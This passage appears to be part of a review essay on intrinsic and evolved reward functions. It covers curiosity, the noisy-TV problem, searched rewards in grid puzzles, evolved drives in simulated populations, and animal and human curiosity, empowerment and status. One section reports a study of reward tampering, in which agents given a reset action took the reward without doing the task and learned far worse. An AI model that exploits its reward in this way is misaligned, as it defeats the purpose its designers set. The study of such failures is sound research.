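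The researchers then gave the learned reward to agents unlike those that had shaped it. Some had left swapped with right and up with down, some had four extra diagonal moves, and some learned by Q-learning instead of the original method. The reward helped all of them, because it depends on where an agent ends up and what it reaches, regardless of which movement got it there. The recurrent policies of Duan and colleagues, which learn how to explore without a drive, did better than the learned reward with the original controls but did poorly once the researchers swapped the directions.

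This is a reason to expect selection to favor storing knowledge in rewards when bodies change faster than goals. The reward's generality differs in kind from that of FAST, though, because Zheng and colleagues changed the agent but not the world. If B became the best object, the same reward would presumably keep steering agents away from it.

### The noisy television

Prediction error long seemed to be one of the most general drives. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents received no reward for points and no signal that a game had ended. With the best version of the prediction-error reward, they scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games.

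In Breakout, for example, the player scores by knocking out bricks with a ball. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and surprising, while losing the game brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore keeps the ball in play to see new patterns, and scores as a by-product.

Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity worked across dozens of games in large part because designers had arranged most of them so that progress leads to new things. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

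To find curiosity's weak point, the researchers tested agents in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while those with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward reliably.

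This happens because the reward for an outcome with predicted probability $p$ is $-\log p$. If the television has 32 equally likely channels, even a perfect model can give the next one a probability of only 1/32, so every press earns 5 bits, however much the agent has learned. Walking down a corridor the agent knows well earns nothing. With a perfect model, the agent's average reward is the entropy of what happens next, so it seeks out the most random thing it can find.

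*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that prediction error overestimates the value of watching random events, such as tosses of a fair coin, because the agent keeps making errors when it has nothing left to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the mistake as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, with aleatoric uncertainty, which doesn't.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) offers a later remedy, using the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will stay interested in the leaves indefinitely. The method instead predicts only features that help reveal which action the agent took, so it ignores the leaves, which the agent's actions don't move. But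 a television with a remote control does respond to the agent, and Burda and colleagues found that it slowed down agents with this remedy as well.

Noise can almost completely prevent a curiosity-driven agent from learning what is predictable. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested agents in a grid of 900 cells, half of which showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent using the first of two curiosity rewards that Schmidhuber published in 1991 had an average prediction error of 7.11 on the predictable half. The best possible error on pure noise is 7.07, so the agent predicted these cells no better than it could have predicted noise.

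An outer loop can select against this weakness only if its worlds contain such noise. In worlds without it, prediction error and learning progress lead to similar behaviour, and selection may well favour prediction error because it is simpler to compute. FAST might cope with a television, since its network could learn that every random picture follows the same button press and make the same guess before and after the picture changes. That would be luck, because the search that found FAST did not test for it.

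### Four drives and a held-out task

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tests both the strengths and weaknesses of a reward found by search. Metoyer publicly committed to the tests before the search began. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and all its tasks are MiniGrid puzzles.

The reward has four built-in needs, for seeing new views, picking things up, putting them down, and toggling things, which means opening or closing doors and opening boxes. Each need is a number $h_k$ between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. The matching event lowers it, and it may refill over time. With a weight $w_k$ for each need, the reward at each step is the fall in total drive:

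$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

Selection can adjust 12 numbers, which set each need's weight, the relief from one event and the refill rate. Weights can be negative, so selection could make an event unpleasant. The agent also receives the task reward.

Metoyer searched this space with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that shifts its sampling towards the best candidates so far, and separately with random draws. Each search tried 120 rewards on two training puzzles, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, with three runs of each reward per puzzle. Rechecking the finalists brought the total to 1,560 runs. The score was the agent's average success rate throughout training, so agents that learned faster scored higher.

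In the reward that CMA-ES selected, all four weights were positive. The first pickup of an episode empties its need and earns a reward of $0.632 \times 0.5^2$, or about 0.16. That need never refills, so later pickups earn none. The same holds for the first drop and the first toggle. Only the need for new views refills, over about 258 steps.

Metoyer then trained fresh agents, 20 for each reward and puzzle, including a version of KeyCorridor that neither search had used:

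| Reward | DoorKey (in search) | UnlockPickup (in search) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Selected by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the held-out puzzle, the reward found by CMA-ES beat the task reward, the novelty bonus and the random-search reward, as Metoyer had predicted. Fitness was success at a task and gave exploration no special credit, yet the resulting drives still helped in a new puzzle. This search is therefore better evidence for useful built-in rewards than the first search by Alet and colleagues. But only 4 of the 20 agents had solved the puzzle reliably by the end of training, and the held-out puzzle still consists of keys, doors and objects.

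Something besides curiosity probably helped. The novelty bonus on its own did little on the held-out puzzle. Among the random draws, which selection had not yet skewed, rewards that valued toggling averaged 0.204 and those that penalised it averaged 0.068. The pattern for picking things up was similar. Like the Boxes agents, these agents benefited from being rewarded for handling objects. Metoyer had chosen the four events, so the search was almost certain to find that reward.

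The hand-designed reward did far better still on the held-out puzzle, which all 20 agents solved. Besides exploration, it rewarded picking up a key but no other object, and opening the initially locked door but no other door. On UnlockPickup, it rewarded pickups and toggles in general, and its score fell to 0.073. The comparison is confounded because the hand-designed reward's needs also refill, but the ranking depends heavily on whether the designer had built into the reward which events mattered.

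Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that the searched reward failed so often because it gives a bonus only for the first toggle. KeyCorridor has several doors, so an agent may get the bonus at an unimportant door and have no further incentive when it reaches the locked one. If this is right, the reward was general enough to help in a new puzzle, but giving the bonus only once was fitted to the short chain of key and door in the puzzles used to select it.

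On the training puzzles, the reward from CMA-ES had no clear advantage over the one from random search, contrary to Metoyer's prediction. His explanation is that only four choices matter much: pickups and toggles should both have positive weights, and neither of the two needs should refill. A random draw has all four right one time in 16, so 120 draws should include seven or eight good rewards. This gives some support to the idea that a blind process could find useful drives, at least once the right events are available to it.

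### A reset action absent from the search

Metoyer also retrained agents on DoorKey with one change. An action that had done nothing now set all four needs to zero, and the agent received the whole resulting drop in drive as reward. This is reward tampering, since the agent gets the reward without doing any of the things the needs stand for.

The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136. This is below the 0.286 that other agents reached with the task reward alone, although the 0.136 and 0.286 come from different sets of runs. With the reset available, 4 of 20 agents solved the puzzle, compared with all 20 without it.

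Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among the seven actions at random. But a single early press is enough to remove the guidance that made the puzzle learnable. It gives a reward of up to 0.64, the most the needs can give in a whole episode, and empties the three needs that never refill, so the first key and the first door then bring no reward. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random.

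An agent could in principle press once, then solve the puzzle and collect both rewards. Tampering did harm because it removed the small rewards that would have helped the agent learn the solution. This fits the view that drives help limited learners, since an agent that already knew how to solve the puzzle would have lost little.

Selection could not have prevented this, because fitness depends only on what happens in the search environments, where the action did nothing. Two rewards that led to the same learning in those environments would get the same score, however many generations the search ran, even if only one still worked when resets became possible.

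Selection may even have made the problem worse. A reset at the start of an episode gives a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of the weights, because every need starts at 0.5. The reset would go unrewarded only if the negative weights were large enough to cancel the positive ones, but positive weights on pickups and toggles made the reward functions useful in the search. The weights found by random search also have a positive sum and would give about 0.18 for an immediate reset, though Metoyer tested only the reward function from CMA-ES.

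### Which selection environments make a drive general

The simplest way to get a general drive is to keep the reward from referring to anything specific. Alet and colleagues selected their programs in a single grid world, but the programs still transferred because the language they were written in described only the agent's own inputs, actions and predictions. This supports Barto's argument that novelty and surprise generalize because an organism's internal workings stay fairly constant.

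When a reward *can* refer to specific things, whether the resulting drive is general or specific depends on what varies between lives. Zheng and colleagues' experiments show this especially well because the same method produced both kinds. The goal in Empty Rooms moved from life to life, and the outer loop built in a reward for visiting new places. Object B was not worth having in any life, and the outer loop built in an aversion to it. Variation makes a taste for a specific thing unreliable, so selection favors drives that still work, such as curiosity. Where an object stays useful across lives, a taste for it is likely to beat curiosity, as the hand-designed reward did on KeyCorridor.

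The agent also has to be able to learn about the variation in time to benefit, and fitness has to cover enough of its life to include that benefit. A score for single episodes includes what the agent loses by trying object A but leaves out most of what it later gains.

It is harder to select for drives that avoid failures, because a trap affects the average score only if it turns up often enough. Suppose that prediction error, being simpler, earns an agent 30 points more than learning progress in worlds without noise, but 60 points less in worlds with a noisy television. Selection will then favour prediction error unless more than a third of worlds have a television, even though it fails badly in those that do.

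There is no selection for resisting a trap that never appeared. Metoyer recommends selecting rewards across tasks with different structures, such as several doors or distracting objects, and including in the search any exploits that the designer can anticipate. Natural selection has no designer to anticipate exploits, so evolved drives should cope with the kinds of noise and shortcut that an animal's ancestors often met, but may have no defence against new ones.

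## Which rewards evolve in simulated populations

The searches over reward functions scored agents on tasks that researchers had chosen. Natural selection needs no such task, because animals that starve or get eaten leave fewer offspring, and the rewards they inherited become rarer. Some simulations copy this process more closely by having agents inherit a reward function, learn from it, and reproduce if what they learn keeps them alive.

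### Selection as the only feedback

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), each simulated organism had two neural networks. An evaluation network produced the reward, and its weights stayed fixed for life. An action network chose what to do, and learning adjusted it to get more of that reward. Evolution set the starting weights of both. An organism whose evaluation network gave high rewards for something harmful would learn to seek it and probably die young.

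Populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one, so evolved rewards can be good enough to make learning worthwhile. The result is weaker evidence about drives, because evolution could also build useful behaviour directly into the action network. It is also hard to tell from a network's weights whether it favours food, safety or something more general.

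### Food and movement

Later work used rewards that are easier to read. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, evolved the reward functions of virtual agents that took turns running a few robots. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, moved to a larger simulated population and gave each agent just two inherited numbers:

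$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of food items the agent eats at a step, and $|a_t|$ is how hard it drives its body. The two weights can be positive or negative, so eating can lower an agent's reward and effort can raise it.

Selection acts through survival and reproduction, without a calculated fitness score. An item of food adds one unit of energy, while staying alive and moving use energy. Agents that are old or low on energy are more likely to die at each step, and those with plenty of energy are more likely to have a child. The child takes 40% of its parent's energy and inherits the parent's reward weights, with random changes that are mostly small but occasionally large. It inherits no learned behaviour, since every newborn starts with a random neural network.

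The first agents had weights close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all agents in all five runs had a positive weight for food, usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect when movement uses energy. In the other two runs it was strongly positive.

Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving helps newborns explore before they have eaten anything and can learn from a food reward. Once they can forage, the same reward makes them waste energy, so Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewards should change between childhood and adulthood. If they are right, the reward for moving is a crude exploration drive that evolved through survival alone, which would fit the searches in which novelty was most useful early in life.

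The researchers didn't test this guess, and chance is a serious alternative explanation. When they let mutation change the weights without selection, the weights first stayed near zero and then spread towards the extremes. A large positive weight for movement could have arisen through mutation alone and persisted because it did too little harm for selection to remove it.

In other runs, useless or harmful rewards persisted. When the researchers added a food with only a fifth of the usual energy, the reward weight for eating it drifted in different directions, and many agents evolved a negative weight. When they added a poisonous food that reduced an agent's energy, most runs evolved a positive weight for eating it. The weight for normal food stayed high throughout. Finding a reward in an evolved agent is therefore not enough to show that selection favoured it, particularly if the reward has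 little effect on survival.

Selection also requires some hardship. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents ate 4.5 times as much and lived about 19 times as long, but their rewards hardly evolved. In a world where food grew in one cluster that occasionally moved to another corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. This is weak evidence against the idea that the movement reward helps agents find food, because most agents never had to look for a new cluster. The cluster moved only after agents had eaten 1,000 items, which took at least 50,000 steps, and the average agent lived for fewer than 7,000.

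### Fear, company and greed

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added predators that evolve alongside their prey. Both species could now also inherit a reward or penalty for seeing prey and another for seeing predators, both of which grew stronger as the nearest animal came closer. Prey evolved a positive movement reward in all five standard runs, more consistently than in the earlier study. The predators' movement reward was positive in some runs and negative in others.

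In most runs, prey evolved a penalty for seeing predators, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In two of the five runs, however, most prey evolved a reward for seeing predators. Prey in these two runs also had a strong reward for seeing each other, and the researchers suspect that living in groups made individual escape less necessary.

About halfway through one run, the prey split into two lineages. One stayed in larger groups and mostly found predators rewarding. The other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The two coexisted for millions of steps, though the solitary lineage eventually outnumbered the other. So selection does not necessarily settle on one best reward function, even in a single environment.

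Prey evolved more fear and a stronger liking for each other's company when predators had larger mouths, which made hunting easier. When food was scarce, more of them evolved a dislike of each other's company, presumably because neighbours compete for food.

The researchers also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that removed ten units of energy, about half of what prey need before they can reproduce. Agents evolved an attraction to pitfalls in all five runs in which the population survived. Uneaten food had piled up around the pitfalls, and a well-fed agent could survive several falls. Selection had produced a reward for pitfalls as a sign of food, even though the pitfalls were harmful. This reward is much narrower than curiosity or a drive for control, but the agents could not have evolved either of those.

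The predators provide some evidence about overhunting. In one run, predators with large mouths evolved strong rewards for both eating and seeing prey. The prey population crashed, and the predators died out soon afterwards. In the five runs where predators with large mouths survived, their reward for eating tended to be negative, which Kanagawa and Doya suggest may have helped keep enough prey alive. But in one of those five runs, the predators had positive rewards for both eating and seeing prey, and theirs was the only population that grew sharply.

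Selection probably did not favour restraint in individuals. A predator that eats more than its neighbours can leave more offspring while helping to exhaust the food supply, so overeating can spread until the population crashes. The comparison of evolved rewards excluded the extinct population, which makes restraint look more common than it would if every run were included. Chance is also hard to rule out, because predators went through only about 50 generations in a standard run.

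### Winning, losing and helping

Rewards for competing and cooperating can evolve too, although the clearest attempt did not use a living population. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) used the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They divided the screen into the areas behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. A reward function could give 1 or 0 for each step the ball spent in each area, so there were eight possible functions.

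Each candidate trained its own agent separately. After every million steps, the researchers tested the agents and removed the worst reward function for each of three goals, then added new candidates until they had tried all eight. The functions that survived were:

| Goal | Ball behind opponent | Ball in play | Ball behind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the most points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose the most points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
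| Keep the ball in play longest | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent needed no reward to lose, since an agent that learns nothing misses the ball anyway. For long rallies, which Muszyński and colleagues call cooperation, rewarding the agent both while the ball was in play and for getting it past the opponent worked better than the first reward alone. This is more surprising, because getting the ball past the opponent ends the rally.

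Although the goal was to win, the search could not have found a reward for being ahead of an opponent, because the reward functions could refer only to the ball's position. The candidates also never played one another.

Long rallies also aren't altruistic, because no agent gives anything up for another. The prey's preference for company may not be altruistic either, since an animal in a group may be protecting only itself. Abrantes and colleagues explain why a real altruistic motive could evolve. A full sibling shares half of an animal's genes on average and a first cousin an eighth, so a gene can spread by making its carrier sacrifice itself to save more than two siblings or eight cousins. Selection therefore favours caring about relatives' survival in proportion to how closely related they are. But Abrantes and colleagues wrote this kind of reward into their agents themselves. Their work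 shows how to train agents that care about relatives, but it doesn't show that a search over rewards would find such a motive.

### Eating and accumulating

An evolved reward for food is easily mistaken for a drive to acquire resources. Suppose an agent gathers ten nuts, eats six and keeps four. A reward of one point for each nut eaten gives it 6. A reward for accumulating depends instead on changes in its stock $M$, which add up over a lifetime of $T$ steps to

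$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(M_{t+1}-M_t) = M_T - M_0$$

If the agent began with nothing, it gets 4 points. An agent rewarded for eating has a reason to store nuts only if it expects to eat them later, whereas one rewarded for accumulating nuts loses a point for each nut it eats and could starve with a full store unless it has some other reward.

Kanagawa and Doya's first simulation can't separate the two, because agents have to eat food to pick it up and can store only energy. A reward for stored energy would give food a positive weight and movement a small negative one, and three of their five runs produced this combination. The reward formula can't represent fullness, so the tenth item of food brings as much reward as the first, however much energy the agent already has. This therefore doesn't show that selection favours insatiable agents.

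Coins provide a better test in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, because the simulated animals could collect them but had no use for them. The animals began with an inherited reward of 0.3 for each coin, along with rewards for eating and reproducing. The supply of coins then rose steadily, until collecting them all left too little time for food and mates.

The rewards in this simulation changed through experience instead of random mutation. Each mother compared the reward she had received from coins with an inherited expectation for her age. If she had received more, her child inherited a slightly larger reward for coins, and if less, a slightly smaller one. Mothers who spent too much time on coins tended to have fewer children, so they influenced the next generation less. In other runs, picking up a coin also raised or lowered an animal's energy and its chance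 of reproducing.

| Effect of picking up a coin | Populations that survived | Final reward per coin | Final reward for eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with inherited rewards fixed | 0 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| None | 10 of 12 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Slightly helpful | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Very helpful | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Slightly harmful | 9 of 12 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Very harmful | 0 of 12 | – | – |

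With fixed rewards, the animals kept learning but still died out, because learning only made them better at getting a reward that was harming them. When the reward could change, most populations survived, and their members still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them. When the reward for coins started close to zero, it stayed there if the coins were useless and rose if they were helpful.

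This is reasonable evidence that a taste for collecting does not always persist once it is in place. The evidence applies less directly to natural selection, because the mothers' experience steered the changes and all the animals shared one learned policy. When the experimenter also let the animals' bodies evolve, all 12 populations died out under the same fast increase in coins.

Hoarding differs from collecting useless coins because a hoarded good is useful until there is enough of it. The helpful coins gave a benefit at every pickup, and their reward reached the highest value the simulation allowed, so the result doesn't show whether the animals would have stopped wanting more once they had enough. The animals also received a small reward for changes in their stock of food cakes, which they could save and eat later. This comes closest to a reward for a useful store, but the experiments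 were designed around coins, and exchanges of the other goods showed no consistent trend.

None of these simulations tested whether selection favours collecting more of a useful resource than agents need, and none offered a reward for outranking other agents. They therefore give no evidence that selection produces an innate drive to hoard or to seek rank, and little evidence against it. A direct test could give agents a winter of known length, let them inherit a reward for the size of their food store, and see whether they keep adding to it once they have enough to last until spring. A second inherited reward could be for having more than their neighbours. It might be useful even to agents with plenty to eat, if the largest store also attracted mates or deterred rivals.

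## What animal and human motives show

Animals have long had to survive lean seasons and compete with rivals, so their motives are evidence about drives that the simulations left out. Animal experiments also first led researchers to take the idea of built-in curiosity seriously. However, researchers have to infer an animal's reward function from what the animal will work for or put up with.

### Curiosity that food does not explain

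In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles without outside reward. He argued that they had a drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues describe similar findings. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross a painful electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

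The psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought Hull's account of curiosity as a learned reward became less plausible as evidence built up about what triggers exploration and how soon after birth it appears. Experiments that remove other rewards for exploring also count against Hull's account, because the opportunity to explore doesn't lose its effect the way a learned reward would.

This is good evidence that animals don't learn curiosity from food. It doesn't show that exploring is a reward, because evolution could have given animals a habit of exploring with no reward attached. The bar-pressing monkeys are better evidence that it is. No monkey is born pressing bars, so if one learns to press a bar for a view, the view is working as a reward. A very flexible learner might press the bar because it expects the view to be useful later, but that explanation seems strained if the view never leads to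 anything.

The experiments also point to more than one possible drive. A drive for control explains the monkeys' work on Harlow's puzzles about as well as curiosity does, because a monkey working on a mechanism makes things happen. Curiosity better explains why monkeys looked through the window, since they couldn't affect what they saw outside.

### Information that changes nothing

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered macaque monkeys drinks of water that varied in size. The monkeys chose to find out the size in advance, although knowing it didn't get them more water.

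A monkey that cared only about water would have no reason to find out early which drink it will get. Suppose a large drink is worth 1, a small one is worth 0, and each is equally likely. A monkey that finds out early expects either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, the same as a monkey that waits, so something other than water must make the early answer attractive.

A monkey that prefers early news about food or drink may find information rewarding, or it may be more pleased by good news than upset by bad news. If good news adds 0.2 in value, bad news subtracts 0.1, and the two are equally likely, early news is worth 0.05 on average, even to a monkey with no interest in information itself. If information is rewarding, the reward may be limited to news about food and drink.

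The researchers also found that the same dopamine neurons signal both expected water and expected information. Recording these neurons is about as close as anyone gets to measuring an animal's reward function. However, dopamine neurons also respond to things an animal has learned to associate with reward, so their activity doesn't show that the monkeys were born valuing information.

People do something similar when they stay up late for an election result they could read in the morning. But early news is often useful, so a learned habit of seeking it could persist even when the news isn't useful. Laboratory monkeys make the same choice repeatedly, which gives them a better chance to learn that the information is useless.

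### Twenty drives in a simulated fly

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which drive best explains an animal's behaviour when it has no task. They trained simulated fruit flies with 20 different built-in rewards and compared them with real flies.

The real flies came from an earlier experiment by Luke Brezovec and colleagues. Nine flies walked on a floating ball in the dark, with their heads held still, while the researchers recorded activity across their brains. In one small region, the difference in activity between the two sides weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

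Each simulated fly had a realistic body and chose one of seven actions every tenth of a second: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping or grooming. It learned over 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and smells, rewarded only by its drive. The drives included prediction error, learning progress and four variants of empowerment. Kutscher and colleagues then stopped the learning and ran each fly on a virtual ball for nine half-hour sessions, without sight or smell.

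Nine of the 20 drives produced flies that, in at least some sessions, never turned or turned in only one direction. The best match was DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need), which rewards an agent for developing skills that lead to recognisably different situations, and for varying its actions within each skill. It is related to empowerment and resembles the method that trained the Crafter agents. The next best match was Never Give Up, a curiosity method. The table shows how accurately the researchers could predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead, where guessing would score 50%.

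| Fly | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

In real flies, internal activity predicts turns about 1.1 times as well as movement does, and the ratio is the same for DIAYN. DIAYN's nine sessions also covered much of the range of left and right preferences among the nine real flies, but its turns were considerably easier to predict than a real fly's.

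This gives some support to the view that control comes first, although none of the four standard empowerment variants matched the flies as well as DIAYN did. The test also put curiosity at a disadvantage, because a fly in the dark with its head held still has little to explore. DIAYN may have succeeded partly because each DIAYN fly kept one skill for a whole session, which would tend to produce lasting preferences. The researchers partly address this concern by showing that an untrained DIAYN fly and a fly with another skill-based drive, both on the same schedule, had a much narrower range of preferences.

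Even a perfect match wouldn't show that flies find variety rewarding. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a fly's brain is too limited for many strategies, so each fly explores in one fairly fixed way, and selection favours populations whose members explore differently. If so, the variety among flies is like a plant's mix of seeds for wet and dry years. It would help the population without being a drive in any individual.

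The same paper cites experiments in which mice seek out highly variable sights and sounds even when there is nothing to learn from them, and their preference can grow as the stimuli become familiar. This is hard to explain with theories that treat curiosity as a reward for learning progress or information gain. That reward should fade with familiarity, so the mice behave more like the agents that couldn't leave the noisy television.

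### Do people seek empowerment?

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues looked for a drive for control in 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for instance, which the player can use in new combinations. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. Players get nothing for their discoveries except the chance to make more.

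The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make, rather than as a quantity in bits. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to only one. Players don't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers used neural networks to estimate from the words' meanings which combinations would seem promising. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen.

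Empowerment predicted the choices with a regression weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for uncertainty, the tendency to pick elements the player had rarely used. Players were also more likely to continue after finding empowering elements. The largest weight, 1.76, was for picking elements they had just used, the opposite of the foraging bird's preference. This is partly because the game leaves elements from a failed combination in the play area. Accounting for this didn't weaken the result for empowerment.

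A more serious rival explanation is that players just want their combinations to succeed. A combination that makes nothing can't be empowering, so a player who wants any new element at all will seem to be seeking empowerment. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures with failures, the weight for empowerment was 0.08, which is clearly above zero but much smaller than the headline figure. The drop doesn't measure exactly how much success explains, because the two analyses also calculate empowerment differently.

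Brändle and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the game with two groups of about 100 people. The rules were the same for both, but one group saw meaningful names and pictures while the other saw meaningless names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the first group and no positive effect in the second. This suggests that people use what they know about the world to judge which elements will open up more options. The second group may still have had a drive for control but been unable to tell which elements were empowering.

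*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) criticises work on empowerment, including this study, for often assuming that an agent's model of the world stays fixed. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't learn. Real players learn from every attempt, so some choices that seem motivated by empowerment may instead be ways of finding out how the game works.

These results could all reflect either a drive for empowerment or a strategy for discovering more elements. Someone who only wants to discover as many elements as possible should also make "human" early, because it leads to so many others. A better test would be to tell players that they have one combination left and let them choose between an empowering element and an equally new one that leads to no others. A preference for the empowering element would be much harder to explain as a means to further discoveries.

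### Rank as an end and as a means

Status raises the same problem. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. Status in this sense differs from power, which rests on control over resources or the ability to punish.

Their review gathers a lot of evidence that people care about status. In one set of studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status reported well-being that was, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, people who felt respected reported greater well-being in every region. People in five countries also gave up money for applause, though the amount varied by country.

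Anderson and colleagues conclude that the desire for status is fundamental, which by their criteria means that it can't derive from another motive. The alternative they examined closely was the need to belong. Status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt, so the desire for status is probably not just a desire to be liked. But Anderson and colleagues don't similarly rule out that people want status for the resources and influence it brings. They even argue that these benefits would produce a widespread desire for status today, regardless of our evolutionary history. The desire for status could therefore be universal because everyone learns it.

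The applause experiments come closer to a test, since applause is worth little by itself. But most people have spent their lives in places where approval leads to other good things, and a learned taste for approval could take a long time to fade.

Evolution could have built in a drive for rank only if rank helped people reproduce. In *Men’s status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies and found that status had an average effect of 0.19 on men's reproductive success. For nonhuman primates, the effect of male rank on mating success was 0.80. The abstract presents both figures as correlations, but the analysis used a transformed scale on which 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. The two scales are almost the same at 0.19, so status would account for only about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive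 success. Selection can act on differences this small over many generations.

The effect was similar among foragers (0.18), small-scale gardeners (0.17) and farmers (0.18). It was higher among herders (0.29), though not significantly so. These results count against the idea that status began to matter for reproduction only when people had land and livestock to fight over.

The analysis is weaker evidence about a drive for status. The studies measured status by strength and size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and von Rueden and Jaeggi note that only political influence comes close to status itself. The others are mostly traits that help a man gain it. A good hunter might have more children because he brings home more meat, even if nobody admires him and he doesn't care about being admired. Selection could favour size, skill and a taste for meat without favouring a reward for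 outranking other men. The analysis also leaves out women, whose reasons for seeking status may differ.

### Satiation, danger and age

Natural drives usually vary in strength. Food is less rewarding to a full animal, and Hull's theory explains this by treating reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit. Fullness only partly limits the reward, because animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others and will eat food that has no obvious benefit to their bodies. Danger similarly limits exploration. Singh and colleagues point out that exploring helps an animal find food and escape later only if the animal is suitably cautious. The rats on the electrified grid show that pain does not always stop exploration, but an animal that ignored danger altogether would probably not live long.

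Motives also vary with age and family. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, according to von Rueden and Jaeggi, men have fewer affairs as they gain dependents. In many societies, fatherhood is associated with lower testosterone, which may shift men's pursuit of status from finding mates towards building alliances. Similarly, in the searches over reward schedules, the best reward for a young agent was often a poor one for an older agent.

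The desire for status may not satiate as hunger does. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told to play a highly respected negotiator cared more about getting respect from their opponent than other participants did. In another, people who learned that their group admired them then contributed more to it. Rank depends on what other people have, so it is never secure in the way a full stomach is. But these experiments were too short to show whether the desire keeps growing over a lifetime.

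Satiation can also fail when an animal gets reward by an unnatural route. Animals that aren't short of food or water will work enthusiastically for electrical brain stimulation, presumably because it bypasses the processes that normally make eating and drinking less rewarding. Selection never had to guard against electrodes, just as it never had to guard against the reset action in Metoyer's puzzle.

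### How far the analogy goes

Monkeys, rats and people are all mammals and may have inherited curiosity from a shared ancestor, so they are not independent trials. A single evolutionary history can't show whether curiosity was likely to evolve or did so by luck. Finding a clear drive in flies, which are only very distantly related to mammals, would therefore be more informative than finding another in monkeys. Researchers can restart an artificial outer loop from scratch as often as they like, and repeated runs don't always produce the same result. For example, the simulated populations evolved opposite rewards for movement. But researchers tend to reuse the same learning methods and test worlds, so artificial runs are not fully independent either.

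Exploring can also kill an animal. In most artificial searches, an agent that makes a bad mistake starts another episode, so selection does little to favour caution. It may not favour stronger curiosity either, because random exploration may be enough when mistakes do little harm, and a special reward for exploring would then add little. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, suggest that actions with serious downsides favour a different ability, that of trying things out in the imagination first.

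They also describe the human environment as open-ended, meaning it keeps producing things nobody has met before, and they see curiosity as an adaptation to this. A grid puzzle with a key and a door soon stops producing anything new, so curiosity has less time to be useful in an outer loop that uses only such puzzles than it does in nature.

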